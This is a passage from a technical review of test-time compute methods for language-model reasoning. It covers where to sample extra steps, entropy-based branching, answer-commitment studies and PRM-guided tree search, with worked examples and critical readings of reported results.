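Legrand and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 MATH problems, comparing sampling 16 candidates at only the first few steps with sampling 16 at every step, up to a limit of 40 steps. Accuracy peaked when they sampled at somewhere between the first one and the first five steps, and was lower when they sampled at every step. In a 40-step solution, sampling at the first three steps would generate 85 candidate steps, compared with 640 for sampling throughout.

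Extra compute clearly did harm here when spent in the wrong place, but this result does not establish that early steps matter most. Legrand and colleagues did not test sampling at only the middle or late steps. They suspect that repeatedly choosing the most confident candidate eventually makes the reasoning brittle. If so, the later losses may come from the selection rule, and later samples might still help if a good step checker chose among them. The model was also small and instruction-tuned, not trained to write long reasoning traces, and the exact cut-offs in the paper's text differ from those in its figure.

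### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, looked for a sign of good reasoning inside the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the output of the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same final calculation to an earlier layer and see what the model would have predicted at that depth. Chen and colleagues compared each layer's prediction with the last layer's, using a measure of difference called Jensen–Shannon divergence. A token "settles" at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. If that happens in roughly the last 15% of layers, they call it a deep-thinking token. For a model with L layers, the deep-thinking ratio of a trace is:

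DTR = (tokens that settle at layer ⌈0.85L⌉ or later) / (all tokens in the trace)

In a 36-layer model, a token counts only if the model's prediction of it settles at layer 31 or later. In one example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. The measure therefore shows where the model revised its prediction of a token most, not how much the token affected the answer.

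Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four benchmarks, with 25 traces per question. For each combination of variant and benchmark, they sorted the traces into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for length. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the ratio and −0.594 for length. Longer traces tended to be wrong more often, so shortness is a fairly good predictor of accuracy too. The ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in 2 of the 32 combinations, and shortness did in 3.

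Those correlations are computed from averages over five groups, which hide most of the variation between individual traces. Question difficulty may also explain part of the correlations, since hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more errors. The ratio seems to predict correctness somewhat better than length does, but the results give little indication of how well it would predict the correctness of a single trace.

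Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among openings. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 traces, calculates the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, completes the top half and takes a vote among their answers. It matched or beat a vote among all 48 in all eight tests, with about half the tokens. With the larger model, choosing by self-certainty did worse than Think@n on three of four benchmarks. Think@n's gains over the full vote were small. On AIME 2025, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 92.7% to 94.7%, a difference of less than one of the 30 problems, and the paper elsewhere gives the full vote's accuracy as 90.0%. Fifty tokens may also be barely enough to restate a problem, so the ratio could reflect the style of an opening more than the quality of the reasoning.

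### When the answer stops changing

In truncation studies, researchers cut a trace at successive points and make the model answer immediately, as in budget forcing, to find the point after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this after every sentence. Averaged over the paper's tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

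That average varies widely by type of task. The answer almost never changed when the model had to pick a software tool. It changed at least once on about 41% of multiple-choice questions and 81% of mathematics problems with numeric answers, counting brief reversals. A model can often guess a multiple-choice answer immediately, but it usually has to work out a numeric one. Even on harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the answer.

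In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answer often became fixed in a single sentence of the trace, which they call the commitment boundary. They left out traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or gained little confidence from it. The boundary's position varied between models, coming after 13–23% of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

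Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The model kept its original answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The two tests were not quite equal, because in the first they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. The gap is still large, and it fits the truncation results.

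A cruder cut gives a rough idea of how much accuracy falls when reasoning stops too soon. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) divides traces at tokens where the model's prediction of the next token was especially uncertain. Discarding the last four segments removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and reduced accuracy by 8.6%.

Other results suggest that late reasoning is more valuable. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut traces at every tenth of their length and tested five open models on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. Replacing the reasoning with random tokens or a trace from another question removed most or all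 of the benefit, so the gains did not come simply from a longer input.

These findings are compatible because a smooth average can hide sudden changes. If ten traces each reach the right answer at a different tenth of their length, average accuracy rises steadily even though each trace changes only once. Late tokens can also be wasted on some questions but essential on others. Cutting every trace at the same point would save compute on the first group but lose correct answers on the second.

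### Regenerating single sentences

A truncation test, which cuts a trace short and forces an immediate answer, can miss the value of a plan. A model may choose the right method early but be unable to give the answer until it has done the calculation. The calculation then appears to decide the answer, even if the plan had already determined the calculation.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, got around this by letting the model finish. For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, where the model could write something else. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning, because a paraphrase shows little about whether the original sentence mattered. The importance of a sentence S is then:

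importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answers after a different sentence) ‖ p(answers after S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the pen problem, suppose the answers split evenly between 4 and 14 after a different sentence, but 80% are 4 and 20% are 14 after S. Then the importance of S is about 0.22, using natural logarithms. If S doesn't change the split, its importance is zero.

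Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 10 MATH problems that it solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. When they forced the model to answer immediately, sentences containing calculations seemed most important. When they let it continue reasoning, the most important sentences were those where it planned or expressed uncertainty, including where it backtracked. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern on the same problems. Twenty traces per model is a small sample, but the contrast shows that how importance is measured can change which steps appear to matter.

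In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first gets 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct final answer falls from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rises sharply in sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. It later gets 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. The conflict with 20 leads it to find the mistake. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has changed its method but has not yet calculated anything.

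### Early steps, later plans and checks

The case for early steps is strongest where a model chooses its method, because improving that choice also improves everything that depends on it. Early errors may also be easier to correct. Ballon and colleagues took traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and had other, mostly stronger models continue from partway through. On GPQA Diamond, these models reached the right answer in 43–68% of cases when they continued from the first 20% of the trace, compared with 26–50% from the first 80%. Some of that difference is probably because questions that are still wrong after 80% of a trace are likely to be harder.

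But a model can choose a new method at any point. In the base-16 problem, the decisive sentence came after a complete and plausible wrong solution. A rule that uses all the extra compute on the first few steps would leave none for a later change of plan. A sentence's function seems to be a better guide than its position to where extra compute should go, though planning sentences often come early.

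The evidence on checking is more mixed. Bogdan and colleagues found that regenerating self-checking sentences had little effect on the answer. Some parts of the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each earlier token contributes to the current calculation, gave heavy weight to those sentences, but attention alone does not show that a sentence changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues also found frequent rechecking after the commitment boundary, with almost no effect. The lack of effect is partly a matter of definition, since a check that overturned the answer would normally fall before the boundary.

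Extra checking looks most useful while the answer is still open or the prefix contains an error, and least useful after the model has settled on a correct answer. von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", helped models recover from disruptions. Paraphrasing a correct trace removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though the content stayed the same. However, recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the trace.

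Finding these moments by regenerating every sentence takes too much compute to be practical. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each about half a trace long on average, mapping one trace would take roughly 30 million tokens. Practical methods need a signal available as the model writes, such as its uncertainty at forking tokens, where a trace may take different directions.

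## Branching where the model is uncertain about the next token

A model already computes next-token probabilities at every position, so measuring its uncertainty takes almost no extra compute. When several tokens have similar probabilities, continuations from that point may reach different answers, which makes it a natural place to branch.

### Token entropy

Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the possible next tokens. At position t it is:

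H_t = −Σ over tokens j of p(j at position t) · log p(j at position t)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. Suppose a model working on the pen problem has just written "16 × 5 =", and gives "80" a probability of 0.999 and "70" a probability of 0.001 (treating each number as one token). The entropy is 0.008, using natural logarithms. At the start of the next sentence, the model might give "So" a probability of 0.4, "Wait" 0.3, "Next" 0.2 and "Alternatively" 0.1, which makes the entropy 1.28. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.01 in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

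Entropy doesn't measure whether the model is right. If the model had given "70" a probability of 0.999, the entropy would still be 0.008.

### Forking tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. Among common tokens, those with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which link one part of the reasoning to the next. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy minority "forking tokens".

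Wang and colleagues then tested the forking tokens by changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one favours the most likely token. They used one temperature for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest, and varied one at a time. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens worked much better than raising it at other tokens, which could turn the output into nonsense.

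This makes sense because randomness at "however" can change the approach, while randomness in the middle of a number usually just gives a wrong number. But the test only changed how a single trace unfolds and didn't measure whether several continuations from a fork are worth the tokens they use. In the paper's best-known result, which is about training, updating a 32-billion-parameter model on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave AIME scores 8 to 11 points higher than updating it on all tokens.

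### From uncertainty to branches

*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) branches at forking tokens, using a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy. When the entropy of the next token is above the threshold, the system may start a separate branch from each of the most probable tokens, and those branches can fork again. Otherwise, the model samples one token as usual. The tree grows level by level until it has 20 branches, each of which then continues to an answer.

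Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLook*, argue that scores for single tokens are too noisy, because a choice of wording can make them jump even when the logic is sound. They use a related measure of confidence and average it over 512 tokens. For one token it is:

C_t = −(1/k) · Σ over the k likeliest tokens of log p(token)

With k = 2, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 give a confidence of 3.45, and an even split gives 0.69. The score is high when one token dominates, because the unlikely alternatives have very negative logarithms. DeepLook itself uses k = 20. In its main configuration, it works as follows:

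1. The system generates the main trace in segments of 512 tokens and calculates the average confidence of each.
2. It compares the newest segment with the last eight, including the newest. If the newest segment's confidence is at or below the 10th percentile of the group, the system stops to branch.
3. It discards that segment and samples 64 replacements, each 512 tokens long.
4. It extends every replacement by another 512 tokens, averages the confidence over the extension and then throws the extension away.
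5. It keeps roughly 10–25% of the branches, choosing those with the most confident extensions and keeping more if the original drop was large. The best branch becomes the main trace. The others run to an answer without branching again.
6. After at most two rounds of branching, it takes a majority vote among the main trace and the completed branches.

Steps 3 and 4 generate 65,536 tokens per round. The look-ahead is there because a continuation can start plausibly and soon become unstable.

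The trigger is less selective than a 10th-percentile cutoff suggests. With only eight values, a segment falls at or below the cutoff roughly whenever it is the least confident of the eight. If confidence varied at random, that would happen about once every eight segments. When Yang and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds in a separate test, the trigger fired 5.5 times per problem on average. With a limit of two, many traces probably reach it early.

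*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim et al., 2026) reduces the process to a single fork. The model first writes 2,048 tokens, choosing the most likely one at each step. The system then finds the position where a confidence score is lowest, samples 32 continuations from just before it and takes a majority vote. It does not monitor or prune the continuations.

Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, instead vary the number of branches. Their method, EDEN, is a form of beam search that looks for the most probable text. At each token, every surviving candidate gets this many branches:

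B = max(1, ⌊B_max · H / log V⌋)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and B_max is the maximum number of branches, which is five in the main tests. This rule can require very high entropy before it adds a branch. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the fork with an entropy of 1.28 in the pen problem would get only one branch. A second branch would require an entropy of 4.7, which is the entropy of an even choice among 110 tokens. The software can be set to consider only the 20 most likely tokens, in which case log V falls to 3.0 and the same fork gets two branches.

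### Accuracy and token use

For each method, the table gives two comparisons with independent sampling. MATH-500 is a set of 500 MATH problems, GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and HMMT is another competition.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Branching | Independent sampling | Compute: branching vs independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-Tree | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 83.4% | 80.6% (any of 20) | 20 answers each |
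| Entropy-Tree | Qwen2.5-14B | MATH-500 | 85.6% | 88.4% (any of 20) | 20 answers each |
| DeepLook | DeepSeek-R1-8B | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 82.3% (vote of 512) | 12.7 vs 401 million tokens |
| DeepLook | Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.4% (vote of 512) | 9.7 vs 276 million tokens |
| Fork-Think | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.8% | 80.1% (vote of 32) | 14.2 vs 20.2 million tokens |
| Fork-Think | DeepSeek-8B | GPQA Diamond | 62.1% | 66.9% (vote of 32) | 54.2 vs 72.4 million tokens |
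| EDEN | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 32.8% | 30.8% (vote of 5) | 840 vs up to 2,000 expansions per question |
| EDEN | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 80.5% | 78.7% (vote of 5) | 598 vs up to 2,000 expansions per question |

The Entropy-Tree percentages are pass@20 scores, which count a question as solved if any of the 20 answers is right, so they don't measure the accuracy a user would get. Across three models and seven benchmarks, Entropy-Tree had the higher pass@20 in 15 of 21 comparisons, tied in four and lost in two. But varied answers can raise pass@20 even when they are guesses; on four-option questions such as those in GPQA, 20 random guesses would include the right answer 99.7% of the time. The mathematics results are more informative. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, about 13 branches did as well as 20 independent answers. Wei and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers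 of answers, and since branches share prefixes, the tree should need fewer tokens to produce the same number.

DeepLook has by far the largest savings. Across four models and four competitions, it matched or beat the 512-trace vote in 13 of 16 cases with 94–98% fewer tokens. But a 512-trace vote uses so many tokens that it is easy to undercut. In the AIME 2025 example, DeepLook's 12.7 million tokens would cover about 16 independent traces per problem, so a compute-matched comparison would use a vote among 16. DeepLook scored 86.7%, well above the 76.9% for a single trace and also above the 512-trace vote, but with only 30 problems per benchmark, its lead over the vote is little more than one problem. Yang and colleagues also compared DeepLook with an existing confidence-based pruning method. DeepLook used 87.3% fewer tokens on average, and they found no statistically significant difference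 in accuracy. The token counts leave out the memory needed to run 64 branches at once.

Fork-Think has a fairer baseline, because it and independent sampling both produce 32 answers. Al-Khalili and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Fork-Think used 3–30% fewer tokens and took 38–57% less time than independent sampling, and its accuracy ranged from 4.8 points lower to 4.0 points higher. Sharing a prefix explains only part of the saving in tokens. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, independent traces averaged about 21,000 tokens, so sharing at most 2,048 of them could save no more than 10%. The actual saving was 30%, so the continuations must also have been much shorter than the independent traces. They could have been shorter because the model wrote the opening by choosing the most likely token at each step, rather than because of where the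 system forked.

EDEN's results are weaker evidence about reasoning traces, because the models were small and instruction-tuned, and their answers in the main tests were limited to 400 tokens. EDEN beat a five-way vote on all four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and science. Compared with ordinary beam search that keeps three candidates, it was more accurate on three benchmarks and slightly less accurate on GSM8K, though the margins of error overlap on all four. It also used 15–50% fewer expansions than beam search, where an expansion extends one candidate by one token.

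### The theory behind branching more at higher entropy

Evans and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for branching more where entropy is high. They treat the choice of a token as a search for the best option using noisy estimates. A token's value is its own log-probability plus that of the best continuation after it. The second part is unknown, so the system estimates it by exploring, and m units of compute make the estimate more reliable. The chance of choosing the wrong token is then at most roughly:

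P(mistake) ≲ e^H · exp(−c · m · Δ²)

Here Δ is the gap in value between the best token and its closest rival, and c is a constant. Entropy matters in two ways. The term e^H is the effective number of candidates, so higher entropy means more ways to be wrong. Higher entropy also tends to mean a smaller gap, which makes the best candidate harder to identify. To keep the chance of a mistake below δ, the system needs compute of about:

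m ≳ (1/Δ²) · log(e^H / δ)

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the compute needed.

For a fixed total budget, Evans and colleagues model the chance of a mistake at step t as A_t · e^(−κ_t · m_t), where A_t rises with entropy and κ_t, the rate at which compute helps, falls with it. The total is lowest when:

m_t = (1/κ_t) · log(A_t · κ_t / λ)

This is the equal-gain rule again, with λ as the gain from the last unit of compute at every step. They conclude that the best m_t always rises with entropy, but under their formula this holds only when the budget is large enough. Suppose an easy step has a mistake rate of 0.5 · e^(−m) and a hard step has one of 0.8 · e^(−0.1m). With two units to divide, the best split is 1.85 for the easy step and 0.15 for the hard one, because compute hardly helps the hard step. With 40 units, the hard step gets 34.7. Bae found the same shift across whole questions.

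The argument also assumes that continuation values change smoothly. If two tokens lead to similar predictions for what comes next, their best continuations must have similar values:

|value after i − value after j| ≤ Λ · d(predictions after i, predictions after j)

The function d measures how different the two sets of predictions are, and Λ limits how fast the value can change. Evans and colleagues checked this by slightly altering the numerical form of 100 prompts. When the predictions changed, the log-probability of the continuation changed only slightly. But a branch replaces a whole token, which can be a much larger change than those they tested.

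A more serious limitation is that "value" here means the probability of the text. After "16 × 5 = 80" and "16 × 5 = 70", the model may well write the same next words, "pens handed out". Its predictions after the two numbers are then almost identical, and the two texts may have similar probabilities, even though the first leads to 4 and the second to 14. The theory therefore supports branching to find more probable text, which improves accuracy only to the extent that probable text is correct.

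### Uncertainty about wording, and confident mistakes

Entropy can be high even when the choice of token matters little to the reasoning. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's". Either word leads to the same reasoning, but the entropy formula counts them as different options. The same can happen when a model chooses between "×" and "*", or between a new line and a full stop.

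Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often high-entropy tokens serve a planning function. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted any token inside one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. A system that branched at every high-entropy token would therefore branch at most planning tokens, but over 90% of its branches would start at other tokens.

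The true share may be higher, because the phrase list is incomplete. Some of the other branches may also be useful. Pang and colleagues studied a model that decides whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact. In one of the model's responses, the choice between "2024" and "2023" was a real fork, even though neither token is part of a plan.

The most direct fix is to test whether each token affects the final answer. Pang and colleagues take the positions with the highest entropy, replace the token at each one with several alternatives, and generate continuations from each alternative. If enough continuations from any one alternative reach a different final answer, the position counts as a fork. This filters out positions where the alternatives are just synonyms, but testing 10 positions with three alternatives and eight continuations each would require 240 continuations,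 which is reasonable for studying a model but far too many for answering a question. The test also lacks a baseline, so if the model would often have changed its answer after the original token too, the method would wrongly attribute the change to the replacement.

Entropy-Tree has a filter that uses much less compute. Before branching, it checks how strongly the model's most likely next token attends to any single earlier token, and skips the position if the attention is weak. Wei and colleagues designed the filter to exclude words such as "the" and "it". A fixed list of excluded tokens would be simpler, but it couldn't account for words that are filler in some sentences and decisive in others. Other methods measure uncertainty over longer stretches of text, either by averaging it, as DeepLook does, or by comparing several candidate steps.

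Minimum spacing between branch points is also meant to reduce waste, by keeping several branches from exploring the same decision. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agent tasks, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. The method chooses the highest-scoring turns with a minimum gap between them.

None of these repairs helps when the model is confident and wrong. DeepLook did poorly on GPQA Diamond for this reason. With DeepSeek-R1-8B it scored 64.6%, against 71.7% for the method that prunes by confidence, and with Qwen3-32B the two methods scored nearly the same. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which the model invented a fact and then reasoned from it consistently. The look-ahead gave that branch a high score because the model was also confident in the text that followed the invented fact.

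### Does it matter where the branches go?

DeepLook's trigger is based on a correlation between uncertainty and wrong answers. Wrong traces from Qwen3-32B averaged 11.6 uncertain segments, compared with 5.7 for correct ones. The first uncertain segment came 24% of the way through wrong traces and 41% of the way through correct ones. Trace length could explain much of this. Wrong traces tend to be longer, so a trigger that fires at a steady rate will fire more often in them. If it first fires after about the same number of tokens in every trace, that point will also be a smaller fraction of a longer trace.

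Wei and colleagues provide better evidence by testing branch placement directly. Using a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, they compared branching at high-entropy tokens with branching at random positions at the same overall frequency. Random branching did significantly worse, but the way Entropy-Tree branches may exaggerate the difference. At a fork, the system takes the most probable tokens in turn, however unlikely the second one is. About half of all tokens have an entropy below 0.01, and the second choice at these positions has a probability well under 1% and is often an error. If the random version chose tokens in the same way, it would have forced many mistakes into its traces. Sampling normally at each random position would have been a fairer control.

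Fork-Think samples normally, and in its control experiment the location of the fork did not affect accuracy. Al-Khalili and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, forking at the position with the lowest confidence score, the highest confidence score or the highest entropy. All three choices gave 86.0% accuracy, the same as 32 independent traces.

Another problem is that the scoring formula, taken literally, makes the method fork where the model is most certain. The method forks where the average log-probability of the 10 most likely tokens is lowest, and that average is lowest when one token dominates and the other nine have tiny probabilities. This would explain why the most common forking tokens were symbols such as "=", "(" and "x", since Wang and colleagues found that parts of mathematical expressions were among the tokens with the lowest entropy. Regardless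 of how the software applies the formula, moving the fork made no difference to accuracy in this test.

Al-Khalili and colleagues report higher accuracy when the fork falls later in the first 2,048 tokens. But each problem has its own fork, so the analysis compares different problems, and the ones that fork late may be easier.

Much of DeepLook's benefit came from deciding which branches to keep after finding a fork. On HMMT 2025, branching at the usual triggers but following a branch at random raised accuracy over a single trace by 4.9 points with Qwen3-32B and by 0.1 with DeepSeek-R1-8B. With the DeepSeek model, choosing one branch by look-ahead confidence gave 61.9%, a vote without that ranking gave 64.0%, and the full method gave 69.3%. On AIME 2025, lengthening the look-ahead from 32 tokens to 512 raised accuracy from 73.3% to 83.3%, or three more problems.

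*Branching On-Policy Distillation* tests the choice of branching points during training. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes traces and learns from a larger teacher model's score for each token. Chen and colleagues have the student write one trace per question, then choose up to three positions in it and sample two continuations from each, which gives up to seven traces. To choose the positions, they rate each one by combining the student's entropy with its disagreement with the teacher, measured by how much more probability the student assigns to its own text than the teacher does.

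A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with an 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 44.37% accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, compared with 39.09% after training on seven independent traces per question. Both versions included the same extra training to stop the model from generating needless text after its answer. Choosing forks by uncertainty and disagreement also worked better than choosing them at random, which suggests that branch location contributed to the gain.

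All of that branching took place during training. In the evaluation, the student wrote ordinary traces without branching, so the experiment compares models trained on different data. Uncertain positions seem to be good places to collect training data for a student, perhaps because the continuations there are more varied. They are plausibly also good places to branch when answering a question, but this experiment supports that only indirectly. The score also depends on the teacher's disagreement, which is unavailable to a model working alone.

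## Searching step by step with a scoring model

Token entropy can show that a trace might go in several directions, but not which one is right. A PRM is supposed to identify the right one, but a search guided by it works only if the PRM scores unfinished reasoning accurately.

### What a PRM estimates

Developers typically build a PRM by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on steps labelled good or bad, as *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that "good" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the step itself is correct, or that a trace continuing from that point is likely to end in the right answer. In the pen problem, "16 × 5 = 70" is an incorrect step, but a model that often rechecks its work might still reach 4 from there half the time. The step "7 × 16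 = 112" is correct but doesn't help solve the problem.

To decide which prefixes deserve more compute, a search needs an estimate of each prefix's chance of leading to a correct answer. Developers train a process reward model (PRM) to make this estimate, and they get the training labels by sampling several continuations from a prefix and counting how many reach the known answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these counts are noisy. If a prefix has a true success rate of 50%, 16 continuations will produce between 6 and 10 successes about four times in five, which gives labels anywhere from 0.38 to 0.63. The success rate also depends on which model writes the continuations, so a PRM trained on one model's traces may misjudge another's.

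### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Most searches over partial traces follow the same loop, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes. The system keeps a set of unfinished prefixes, a store of finished answers and a remaining budget. It picks a prefix, generates possible next steps, scores them, and then updates the set, the store and the budget.

Beam search extends its prefixes together, one step at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that starts with N candidate first steps. At each depth, the system keeps the N/B candidates with the highest PRM scores and samples B next steps from each, which brings the total back to N.

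With N = 16 and B = 4, the system generates 16 steps at every depth and throws 12 of them away. It never returns to a prefix it has pruned.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can go back. It builds a tree of prefixes over many rounds, each with four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the question, the system moves repeatedly to the most promising next prefix until it reaches one it has not yet expanded.
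2. **Expansion.** The model samples several next steps from that prefix.
3. **Simulation.** The model continues from the new steps to complete answers, and a scorer rates the results.
4. **Backpropagation.** The system uses those ratings to update the average value of every prefix along the path.

In the selection stage, "most promising" means the highest value of:

V(child) + c · √(log n(parent) / (1 + n(child)))

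V is the child's average score so far, n counts its visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours prefixes it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 0.5 and the search has visited the parent 10 times. A child with an average score of 0.8 and eight visits gets 1.05, while a child with an average of 0.6 and one visit gets 1.14. The search tries the second child next, despite its lower average, because that average comes from only one visit.

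Both methods usually sample the same number of next steps from every prefix they expand. Without a limit, sampling four next steps from every prefix produces more than a million prefixes at depth ten. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) therefore caps the number of prefixes at each depth, so a cap of 16 would allow at most 160 over ten steps. The cap limits the total number of prefixes, but it doesn't by itself move compute from easy steps to hard ones.

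Huang and colleagues measured how repetitive a fixed-width search is. They ran a very wide beam search on grade-school problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping 20 prefixes and sampling 20 next steps from each. A separate model converted the continuations from each prefix into vectors (embeddings), which they compared by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions. Most pairs scored above 0.95. Once a model has settled on "7 × 12 = 84", for example, most of the 20 samples of that step just word it differently. Continuations that were more alike also tended to reach fewer different answers, with an average correlation of about −0.5.

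### Search compared with best-of-8

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested whether searching during the trace beats scoring complete traces. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, its accompanying PRM, and 23 problem sets ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2025.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated |
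|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the PRM score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Majority vote among 8 traces | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 6 candidates each | 71.8–71.9% | 202–210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1% | 652–680 million |
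| Adaptive sampling | 70.5–71.4% | 90–143 million |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they used about 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens. Those tokens would have been enough for roughly 20 and 87 independent traces, respectively, so search might have compared even less favorably at equal compute. With six candidates, greedy search, which keeps only the best one at each step, used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 but scored 1.1 points lower.

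Best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, did far worse than every other method. It reached a final answer only 53–57% of the time, probably because short prefixes, which have had fewer chances to go wrong, often outscored long ones, so the search kept returning to early steps.

One unusually low score pulls down the average for MCTS. MCTS had the top score on 6 of the 23 problem sets, more than any other method, but scored only 31.7% on a multiple-choice science and mathematics test where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. A result that close to guessing looks more like a fault in the set-up than poor reasoning. Without that test, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS therefore seems to have used eleven times the tokens for almost no change in average accuracy, rather than making the model worse.

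These results come from a single model and PRM. The model's solutions averaged about ten steps, far fewer than the long traces in which Bogdan and colleagues looked for important sentences. *MedCoast* (2026) reports a more favourable result on biomedical questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a PRM trained for the task. MCTS beat self-consistency over a range of token budgets and kept improving after self-consistency had levelled off. But self-consistency doesn't use a PRM, so the advantage could come from the PRM's scoring rather than the search. Comparing MCTS with best-of-N using the same PRM would show how much the search itself adds.

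### Sampling until the next candidate isn't worth it

Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that varies the number of candidates at each step. It treats every new candidate as a purchase. Suppose the best PRM score so far is m, a new candidate would have an unknown score f, and each sample has a cost c. The system samples again only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost:

E[max(0, f − m)] > c

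This applies the value-of-computation rule to one step of a trace. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best score so far were m, one more candidate would improve it by (1 − m)²/2 on average. If that improvement had to be at least 0.05 to justify generating another candidate, the system would stop once it found one scoring at least 0.68. With a threshold of 0.005, it would continue until it found one scoring at least 0.90.

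In practice, the distribution of scores at a new prefix is unknown, so the system starts with a nearly flat prior. It converts the scores it has seen to log-odds, fits a bell curve to them, and updates the fit after each batch. Cinquin and colleagues tried a constant sampling penalty of 0.05 and one that rises as the budget runs down. The rising penalty allows more sampling early in the search.

Greedy search with a fixed six candidates was slightly more accurate than both versions and used fewer tokens. The version with a constant cost reached 70.5% accuracy with 90 million tokens, and the one with a rising cost reached 71.4% with 143 million.

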